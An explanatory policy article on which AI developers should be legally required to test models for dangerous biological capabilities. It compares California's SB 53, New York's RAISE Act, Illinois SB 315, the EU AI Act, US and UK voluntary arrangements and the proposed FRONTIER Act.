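# Who should have to test AI models for dangerous biological capabilities

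## What biological evaluation duties are and whom they could bind

A biological evaluation duty is a legal obligation to test whether an AI model could help someone cause large-scale biological harm, and to record or report the result. It usually falls on the model's developer, which is the company, university, institute, group or person that trains it. Such duties are new. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate biological risks. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, found that these companies keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate those risks and what they report. Most biological evaluation duties apply only to large companies, but many specialised biology models come from university laboratories, non-profit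 institutes, start-ups and people who modify models published by others. Biosecurity researchers, policy specialists and model builders disagree about whether the law should cover these developers too.

### Dual use

These abilities serve medicine as well as weapons. In gene therapy, for example, doctors need a carrier to get a working gene into a patient's cells, and they often use the outer shell of a small virus, the adeno-associated virus (AAV). According to *Machine Learning Applications for Therapeutic Tasks with Genomics Data* (2021), up to 50–70% of people are immune to the natural shell, so their bodies destroy it before it delivers the gene. Researchers usually address this with directed evolution, in which they make many variants, keep the best and repeat, but most of the results still resemble natural AAV. Machine learning allows a wider search. *Reinforcement-guided generative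 protein language models enable de novo design* (2026) designs AAV shells with a model that learns from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text.

Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) write in *AI and biosecurity*, a policy article in the journal *Science*, that a biological model that can design a benign gene-therapy carrier could also help someone design a more harmful virus that evades the immunity people get from vaccines. Slipping past the immune system makes a carrier better for the patient, but it would make a disease-causing virus more dangerous to everyone else. Research that could help or harm in this way is usually called "dual-use". In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, makes the same point about information, which can lead to a bioweapon or to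 its antidote.

A flat ban on the ability would therefore deprive patients of substantial benefits. An evaluation duty is milder, since it only requires somebody to find out how far a model's abilities go before anyone decides whether to restrict it. Testers look for a "capability of concern", an ability that could materially help cause large-scale harm.

### Two kinds of model, two kinds of user

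General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on broad data, mostly text, code and images, and people use them for many tasks. Biological AI models are trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and they predict or design biological molecules. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. RFdiffusion, from academic researchers, designs new proteins. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA and can generate sequences around a million letters long.

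The terminology is not settled. Some authors write "biological design tools", while others write "biological tools" and include software that runs laboratory robots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a panel of experts, counts AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to many tasks within biology. A narrower use of "general-purpose" that excludes such models is more helpful for deciding legal duties, because a chatbot and a DNA model differ in who builds them, who can operate them and how anyone would test them.

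Language models and biological design tools may also differ in whom they help. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, was early to make the now common claim that language models lower the barriers to misuse, while biological design tools increase the maximum possible harm. A language model can pull together scattered knowledge, explain it at the reader's level, raise points the reader did not know to ask about and help troubleshoot failed experiments. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995 and had also tried to make biological weapons. Its chief biologist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant protocols, but still failed in the lab. Sandbrink thinks tailored advice from an AI assistant might have enabled him to succeed, but notes that some practical know-how, such as the muscle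 memory for using a pipette, cannot be put into words.

Biological models are different because most people cannot do much with them. Halstead judges in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that novices are unlikely to use them successfully, since doing so takes both scientific knowledge and programming skill. The worry is that a well-equipped group or state programme that already has both might use such a model to design something worse than any pathogen it could find in nature.

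Much of the argument about duties depends on whether the main danger comes from novices or experts. If it comes from novices, the models to test are a few chatbots with enormous numbers of users. If it comes from experts, a specialised model from a small laboratory could matter a great deal, even if only a few hundred people can run it.

The distinction is a reasonable first approximation, and Sandbrink called many of the risks speculative. Uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with a model than with other available resources alone, probably doesn't divide neatly between novices and experts. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain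 speed and breadth. State programmes may gain little relative to what they can already do, but a small gain could matter more in their hands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the question as open to debate.

The two kinds of model are also increasingly combined. General-purpose agents, which plan and use software tools on their own, can now operate biological models for users who could not do so themselves. Chan and colleagues also describe a case in which Claude, a general-purpose model, autonomously designed new proteins that bind to a chosen target, and laboratory experiments validated them. A law that assigned duties strictly by kind of model would be hard to apply to such combinations.

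### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* broadly defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or likely effects. In biology, it may be a set of questions about laboratory problems, or an uplift study that compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to make the model produce harmful results, so that its developer can find the weaknesses before someone else does. An audit is an independent check on whether the developer did what the law, or its own published safety policy, required.

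A large company builds and evaluates a chatbot in roughly this order. It first collects and filters its data, and may remove dangerous material. It then trains the model for weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. In a second round of training, the developers refine the model's behaviour, alternating between training and evaluation until they are satisfied with the results. Red-teamers then attack the nearly finished model and its safeguards. The company uses the findings to decide whether to release the model, and with what protections. An auditor can check the records before or after release. Evaluation should also continue after release, because further training and new tools change what a model can do.

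A biological model often takes a shorter route, from training to a paper and a public download. In February 2026 more than 100 researchers backed a proposal in *Science* on access to biological data. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reported that the proposal included a warning that developers sometimes release new biological models without basic safety assessments. A laboratory also can't simply copy the routine for testing chatbots. Halstead points out that red-teaming a biological model might create new dangerous knowledge, whereas red-teaming a chatbot mostly shows whether it will repeat dangerous things that experts already know.

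### Training compute and open weights

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's speed and the share of that speed the chip actually achieves gives an estimate. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) uses this method for RoseTTAFold, a popular model that predicts protein structure, and estimates that training it on eight chips for four weeks took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

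Lawmakers often use compute to set a coverage threshold, the level above which a duty applies, because developers can estimate it before training starts and because language models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for reporting on biological models. RoseTTAFold used about 270 times less compute than that. Halstead considers it an open question whether compute tracks danger in biology.

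A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface, which lets the developer watch for abuse or withdraw access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, which is called an open-weight release. The developer cannot undo such a release because other people already have copies, and users can remove any safeguards the developer put in. Open weights also let other scientists inspect the model, adapt it to their own problems and keep sensitive data on their own computers.

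Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological tools, which found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Evo 2 was among the open releases. According to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, open release speeds up discovery and widens access but leaves much weaker control over use.

### The possible duty-holders

Evaluation duties could bind large companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or start-ups that sell access to a biological model or use one to develop drugs. They could also apply to a university laboratory, which is typically a professor with students and junior researchers, funded by grants. A non-profit institute, such as the Arc Institute in California, which helped build Evo 2, has its own staff and donors but no product to sell. An open developer is anyone who publishes model weights as a matter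 of policy, from Meta to a loose research collaboration. A modifier further trains or alters a model that someone else released. An individual can rent chips and work alone. These categories overlap, and a university laboratory may be an open developer one year and a modifier the next.

Evaluation duties could also bind people who modify existing models, a group that is easy to overlook. The builders of Evo, the forerunner of Evo 2, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, then published the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues recount that within weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on viruses that infect humans. The viruses came from a benign family, and no harm followed, but evaluators would have learned little about the modified model by testing the original before release.

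These developers differ most in how much money they have. A leading general-purpose system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Moulange and colleagues put the computing cost of RoseTTAFold, a biological model, at about $10,000 in 2023 prices, against a reported $63 million for GPT-4, then the strongest language model. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity. For a group that trained its model for $10,000, even a modest evaluation could cost more than the model did. Small budgets are common in this field but not universal, since some biological models cost far more than RoseTTAFold and large companies also build them.

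Developers with more money tend to have more staff for this work. Large companies employ people to test models for biological risk, vet users who want advanced capabilities and monitor accounts. Academics who build models may know much more biology, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that model developers often lack expertise in biosecurity risks, which is a separate skill from biology. Moulange and colleagues add that many cannot pay for strong computer security.

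Whom a regulator would contact depends on the developer's legal form. A company has officers, revenue and usually a product it can withdraw. A university is also a legal person and already answers to funders and safety committees, but one model may have authors at several universities in several countries. An informal collaboration may have no legal existence, so the regulator could contact only its members. The law has also tended to regulate publication lightly. Virtually all open-source licences disclaim liability for misuse, and some US export controls exempt published software and fundamental research.

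Companies and academics have good reasons to publish differently. A company's weights are a commercial asset, which gives it a reason to withhold them. Academics build careers on publishing quickly, and their colleagues expect code, data and weights so that they can check the work. Company practice varies. Google DeepMind limits its protein-design model AlphaProteo to selected researchers, while OpenAI has released open-weight language models. Still, a duty to finish an evaluation before release would disrupt the way academics normally work far more than the way companies do.

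There are three main views on who should have to test. The first is that only the largest developers should, because they build the most capable general-purpose models, can pay for the tests and are few enough for a regulator to watch. The second, held by Bloomfield and colleagues, is that anyone who builds a biological model with dangerous capabilities should have to test it, regardless of who funds the work. The third is that model builders should mostly be exempt, and that safety should rely on existing oversight of risky research, limits on access to the most sensitive pathogen data, and screening of customers' orders by makers of synthetic DNA.

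## Which developers current laws cover

Current laws that call for biological evaluations apply only to developers of very large general-purpose models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws, while the US federal government and the United Kingdom rely on voluntary arrangements. None of these regimes clearly requires developers of specialised biological models to test them for dangerous capabilities, although EU law could be read either way.

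### California

California acted first among the states, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. The act's definitions, as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), determine who must comply. A "foundation model" is one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. It is also a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. Whoever trained a frontier model is a "frontier developer", and is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

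Only large frontier developers have a duty resembling a requirement to evaluate their models. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk and how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

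Frontier developers with less revenue have much lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports, report serious safety incidents, and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They do not have to run any biological tests. Since the threshold is based on revenue, not investment, a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold very little would have only these lighter duties.

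SB 53 covers biological risk through its definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. One listed route to such an incident is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes information available in a substantially similar form without a foundation model. A developer therefore has to consider uplift, because a model that only repeats a public textbook does not create a catastrophic risk under the act.

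The definition also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software, unless the frontier model contributed materially. This matters for agents that operate biological design tools for users. If an untrained user could not run the tool without the agent's help, the agent's contribution is probably material. A large developer would then have good reason to test its agent with such tools attached, but the design tool's developer would still have no duty.

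SB 53 requires each large developer to set its own thresholds, publish them along with its evaluation methods, and follow what it published. The law does not list specific biological tests or set a pass mark.

California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They acknowledged that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It does not have to review the definition of "foundation model", so it could recommend a lower compute threshold without settling whether a model trained only on DNA is broad enough to count as one.

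### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it replaced a compute-based definition of a large frontier developer with one based on revenue. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 and the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue.

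New York's version is somewhat stricter as written. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles catastrophic risk, while California requires it only to describe its approach. New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement every two years, and without a current one the developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the state office does not have to approve the model's safety, so the requirement is only a little like a licence. But the office can consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so large developers' duties could grow without a new act.

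The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York for their academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides shared computing power to New York's universities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which compared the laws before the amendment, found no broad explicit exemption for universities in California's. New York's university exemption survived the amendment, but it does not mention universities in other states and might not protect a laboratory's commercial spin-off. A separate definition limits "person" to individuals and nongovernmental bodies, so the act probably does not cover state universities or government laboratories, even without the exemption.

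For now, the exemption makes almost no practical difference, because a university group would need it only if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would matter a great deal if legislators lowered the compute threshold to cover biological models, since many of those models' developers would be academics.

Illinois adds an outside audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from 1 January 2027 large developers must file a disclosure statement and protect whistleblowers, and a year later they must also have a safety framework and an annual audit.

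The Senate-engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses California's thresholds. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor, who can see unredacted documents, reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements and how well its internal controls work. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

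The auditor does not have to repeat any biological test, so a company whose framework contains a weak test could pass if its staff carry it out faithfully. The auditor needs access to experts in frontier model safety, but the Illinois text does not require anyone on the team to know biosecurity. The text has no exemption for universities, although it defines "person" as New York's law does.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws together set a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states. This is probably right for large general-purpose developers. But all three laws use the same compute threshold, so none of them covers other developers whose models fall below it.

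### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers and requires only developers of upper-tier models to address biological risk. Every "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning a developer that puts one on the EU market, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and that the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems in areas such as recruitment and medical devices, but not the duties on general-purpose models.

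The upper tier is for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model normally belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model that used less. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security. The compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the EU applies no revenue test. A non-profit that trained a language model with more than 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally have the same duties as Google.

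Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which treats biological risk as a systemic risk. Hopkins (2025) points out in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* that the Code covers models that could make attacks more common as well as those that could make an attack more devastating. Companies that don't sign may comply in other ways, but the Commission still uses the Code as a reference when it judges them. GovAI finds the resulting evaluations hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The evaluations are also less consistent in covering trusted-access programmes, which give selected users access that the public doesn't have. This is a weakness for biology because those users may be the people best able to use a model's biological knowledge.

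The EU has begun to apply these duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some of the requests were about safety and independent evaluation.

The Act exempts research models and open-source models in different ways. The research exemption takes a model out of the Act altogether, but Hopkins describes it as narrow because it applies only to models developed solely for scientific research. A model that a laboratory builds to answer its own questions easily qualifies, but it is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that the laboratory publishes for anyone to use, including drug companies.

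The open-source exemption is weaker. Under certain conditions, it excuses providers from the lower tier's documentation duties, but it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Providers of those models must assess biological risk whether or not the weights are public.

### Do biological models fall outside the AI Act?

Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, claims that the Commission's guidance leaves highly capable biological models "completely unregulated". The claim depends on what counts as a general-purpose model, because the Commission can place only general-purpose models in the systemic-risk tier.

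*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for one family of models. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. Users can design new proteins by supplying part of this information and having the model fill in the rest. Anyone can download a version of the smallest of the three models, but the two larger ones are available only through an interface with safety filters.

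Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and is easy for others to build into their own systems. ESM3 clearly meets the last condition. It meets the other two if breadth within one science is enough, but the Act leaves that undefined.

The surrounding text supports both readings. In the recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, lawmakers wrote that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Self-supervised models learn by predicting hidden parts of their training data. ESM3 was trained this way, and even its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating models with systemic risk, gives biological sequences as an example of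 a model's inputs and outputs. But another recital illustrates generality with text, audio, images and video, which suggests that lawmakers mainly had chatbots and similar models in mind.

The European Commission's guidelines strongly favour this second reading. The Commission summarises the test as more than 10²³ operations of training compute plus the ability to generate language, as text or audio, or to turn text into images or video. The guidelines explain that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. They give models for chess, weather and physical systems as examples that fail the test. A genome model could therefore far exceed the compute threshold and still fail because its output is DNA sequences.

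Hopkins suggests two ways to bring biological models back into scope. One is to treat protein and DNA sequences as languages, since the guidelines do not explicitly limit "language" to human language. Qureshi and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the Commission's reasons for choosing language, and they seem right. The guidelines refer to speech, and the test uses language largely because of its role in communication.

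The other, more promising route is paragraph 20 of the guidelines, which allows for a model that fails the usual test but "exceptionally" displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Hopkins argues that ESM3's largest version could qualify because it works across several aspects of proteins. Qureshi and colleagues do not discuss this paragraph, so their conclusion that the guidelines offer no clear route for biological models is probably a little too strong. Still, this route is uncertain and works one model at a time. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

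Even a biological model that qualified as general-purpose would not automatically have to undergo biological evaluation. ESM3's training used less than 10²⁵ operations, so it would have to be evaluated only if the Commission designated it as having systemic risk. The Act bases designation on "high-impact capabilities", which are measured against those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It is not obvious how to compare a protein model with a chatbot by that standard.

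Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission could justify designating ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective, based on the model's documentation and not confirmed by experiment. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. Their analysis gives the Commission a reason to investigate ESM3, but it would be weak support for a legal decision.

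There is also a problem with the compute figures. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations as the training compute of the smallest ESM3, whereas Hopkins gives about 10²⁴ for the largest. Hopkins's version is much more plausible. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small units of data on which a model trains. Using the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, this gives:

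6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹

That is about one-fifteenth of the 10²³ threshold. If the Commission dropped the language condition but kept the threshold, the rule would probably cover the largest ESM3, which already has safety filters, but not the version that anyone can download.

Hopkins's claim is mostly right in practice but overstates the law. A developer that reads the guidelines today could reasonably conclude that it has no duty to test a biological model. The Commission could change this without new legislation by rewriting its guidelines. Qureshi and colleagues recommend this alongside designation. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model could have systemic risk without being general-purpose, adding biological models to the EU's export controls, or using other biosecurity legislation. The Commission has begun to study the field, and its Joint Research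 Centre's *Biological AI models* (2026) examined 480 such models and identified policy considerations for the EU.

### Voluntary arrangements in the United States and the United Kingdom

US federal law imposes no general duty on developers to evaluate models for biological risk. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for developers to give the government access to their models voluntarily and creates no licensing requirement. A 2023 order, since revoked, went further, and bills before Congress would make some testing compulsory.

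Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an earlier executive order from President Trump that set out several ways to challenge laws like the RAISE Act, including through the Federal Trade Commission. If these efforts succeeded and Congress did not replace the state laws, even the largest American developers might have no binding duty in the United States to assess biological risk.

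The United Kingdom also relies on voluntary testing. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, examines advanced models by agreement with the companies that build them. This can let government experts study a model closely before its release, but developers have no legal duty to take part.

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer, it will be an independent non-profit organisation, not a regulator, with £100 million of government funding. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute mostly computing power, credits for using their models, privileged access and technical support. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare for health emergencies and for medicines designed with AI.

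The announced plans do not include testing other developers' models for dangerous capabilities, and they give the lab no power to demand access or delay a release. Its research may still improve the methods that evaluators use. If the government later asked the lab to judge models, its reliance on two leading developers for computing and access would create a conflict of interest.

### Four developers compared

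Four hypothetical developers illustrate how the rules apply. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model using 10²⁶ operations. A non-profit trains a genome model using 10²⁴ operations and publishes the weights. A university group trains a small biological model using 10²¹ operations, and an individual fine-tunes another developer's open model on a few rented chips. All four make their models available in every jurisdiction.

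The table assumes that the company exceeds the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A run of exactly that size would not be covered, but the further training that developers use to refine a model's behaviour counts towards the total, so the company would almost certainly cross the threshold before release.

| Regime | Company, $10 billion revenue, just over 10²⁶ | Non-profit, open genome model, 10²⁴ | University group, 10²¹ | Individual fine-tuning an open model |
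|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of its risk assessments | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement every two years | No duty | No duty; academic research in New York is also exempt | No duty |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Disclosure statement from 2027; safety framework and annual independent audit from 2028 | No duty | No duty, though the text has no university exemption | No duty |
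| EU AI Act | Must assess and mitigate biological risk and notify the Commission | Probably no duty, unless the Commission treats the model as general-purpose | No duty | Normally no duty |
| US order of June 2026 | May give the government access | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| United Kingdom | May agree to government testing | No duty | No duty | No duty |

Most of these results depend on compute. The non-profit's compute is 100 times below the American threshold, and the university group's is 100,000 times below it. New York and Illinois both include individuals in their definition of a person, so someone working alone can be covered. But a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and someone who adds a little training to another developer's model has not. The EU has a separate rule for people who modify models, but a small fine-tuning project would not normally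 trigger it.

The developer's wealth matters less than it appears to from the table. If the $10 billion company also released the non-profit's genome model, the state laws would not require the company's safety framework to cover that model, because the framework applies only to frontier models. Its duties under EU law would depend on whether the model was general-purpose, as the non-profit's would. A company can therefore be among the most heavily regulated AI developers in the world and still have no clear duty to test its specialised biology models.

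The genome model might still fall outside these laws if it were trained with more compute. If the non-profit trained a successor with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the model would pass every compute threshold in the table. But California would still have to decide whether DNA from many species is a "broad data set" and whether a model that writes only DNA has "generality of output". In the EU, the model's training compute would be 20 times the systemic-risk threshold, but that threshold applies only to general-purpose models.

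## The case for binding only the largest developers

Some legislators deliberately leave small developers out of AI safety law. Their main federal proposal in the United States is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin argues that the law should cover only the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, so that start-ups can spend their time building technology instead of dealing with federal red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

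### Why start with a few companies

Few companies can afford to develop the most capable general-purpose models, and their chatbots and agents reach far more people than any specialised biology model. If the main danger comes from novices, a law that binds only these companies would cover most of it.

Large companies can afford the tests. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to assess its models for catastrophic risk only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A testing programme costing $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, would equal at most 1% of that spending. It would also be 1,000 times Moulange and colleagues' estimate of the computing cost of RoseTTAFold, a model that predicts protein structures.

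A regulator can also watch a few companies more closely than a whole scientific field. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the National Security Agency (NSA) to review powerful models before release, and his bill allows 30 days for each review. According to MeriTalk, he thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. A single team that spent 30 days on each of the 480 biological models in the Joint Research Centre's study would need almost 40 years. Most of those models would probably need only a brief review, but someone would still have to decide which ones needed more.

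Testing methods are still immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The institute raises this as a problem for policymakers, but it is also a reason to start with large companies, which can afford to develop tests and repeat them as the methods improve. A university laboratory might spend much of a grant on a test that showed very little.

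Small developers and academic researchers would carry on as they do now. A group designing carriers for gene therapy, for example, would not have to delay a paper to wait for evaluators. Supporters of this view can accept that small developers' models may be dangerous and still hold that testing them would bring too little benefit to justify the burden, or that other safeguards, such as screening DNA orders, deal with the danger better.

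A narrow law may also be easier to pass. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, says disclosure and third-party auditing already have support from both large AI developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Suhas Subramanyam, another co-sponsor, calls the act imperfect but wants a bill that this Congress can pass.

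### Regulating companies instead of models

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that regulation should apply to companies, not to individual models. Models are awkward to regulate because developers keep training them, connect them to new tools and build other models from them. Much of the risk depends on the company's conduct, such as how well it protects its weights, how it uses unreleased models internally and whether managers act on bad test results. A threshold based on a company's size also would not need to change whenever developers learned to get the same capability from less compute.

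Legislators still have to decide how to measure size. Ball's own draft statute sets a threshold of 25 million monthly US users, averaged over a year and counted across the developer's affiliates. On its own, that threshold would cover the developer of a popular chatbot but not a company that had spent billions of dollars on a model it had not yet released. A specialised biology model would almost never have that many users. The FRONTIER Act counts revenue and AI spending instead.

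Company-based regulation could cover more biological AI models than current laws do. If a covered company had to assess everything it built, Google DeepMind would have to assess its protein-design models as well as Gemini. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's finances would determine how heavy its duties are, but those duties would concern only "frontier models".

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

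The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely resemble California's. The compute threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer is any entity that has trained a frontier model or has started to. The bill also sets two higher tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below. A developer enters a tier only if the revenue and spending of the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months both pass that tier's thresholds.

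| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a risk framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department |
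| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The duty to evaluate begins in the middle tier, where a large developer must set thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and assess each of its frontier models against them. As in California, catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons. A developer in the lowest tier must publish any risk assessments it made under its framework, but it does not need a framework, so it could run no biological tests and have nothing to report.

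The FRONTIER Act is stricter than California's law in some respects. California lets developers choose their own methods, while the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include standards for biological testing. For very large developers, an outside body would judge whether the framework was good enough, whereas an auditor checks only whether the company followed it.

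The federal bill's revenue threshold is also much lower than California's $500 million in a single year. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need a framework under the federal bill but not under California's law. If it had earned only $40 million, it would stay in the lowest federal tier.

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Section 3(f) allows the official to "increase" the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation, and requires a review at least every two years of whether an increase is warranted. The commentary *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* reads the clause the same way. This limit fits poorly with the bill's criteria, which require the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in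 algorithms and chips. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, which would normally be a reason to lower a compute threshold, but only Congress could do that.

The bill might not cover a specialised biology model, however much compute its developer used, because it uses California's definition of a foundation model, which a model that writes only DNA might not meet. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which did not become law, had a wider definition that included models "designed to produce outputs relating to biology" as well as general-purpose ones.

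The FRONTIER Act could also stop states from filling the gap. States could not impose new substantive transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The sponsors aim this clause at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. If California later tried to lower its compute threshold, the federal law might block the change. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption of state laws would make it harmful on balance.

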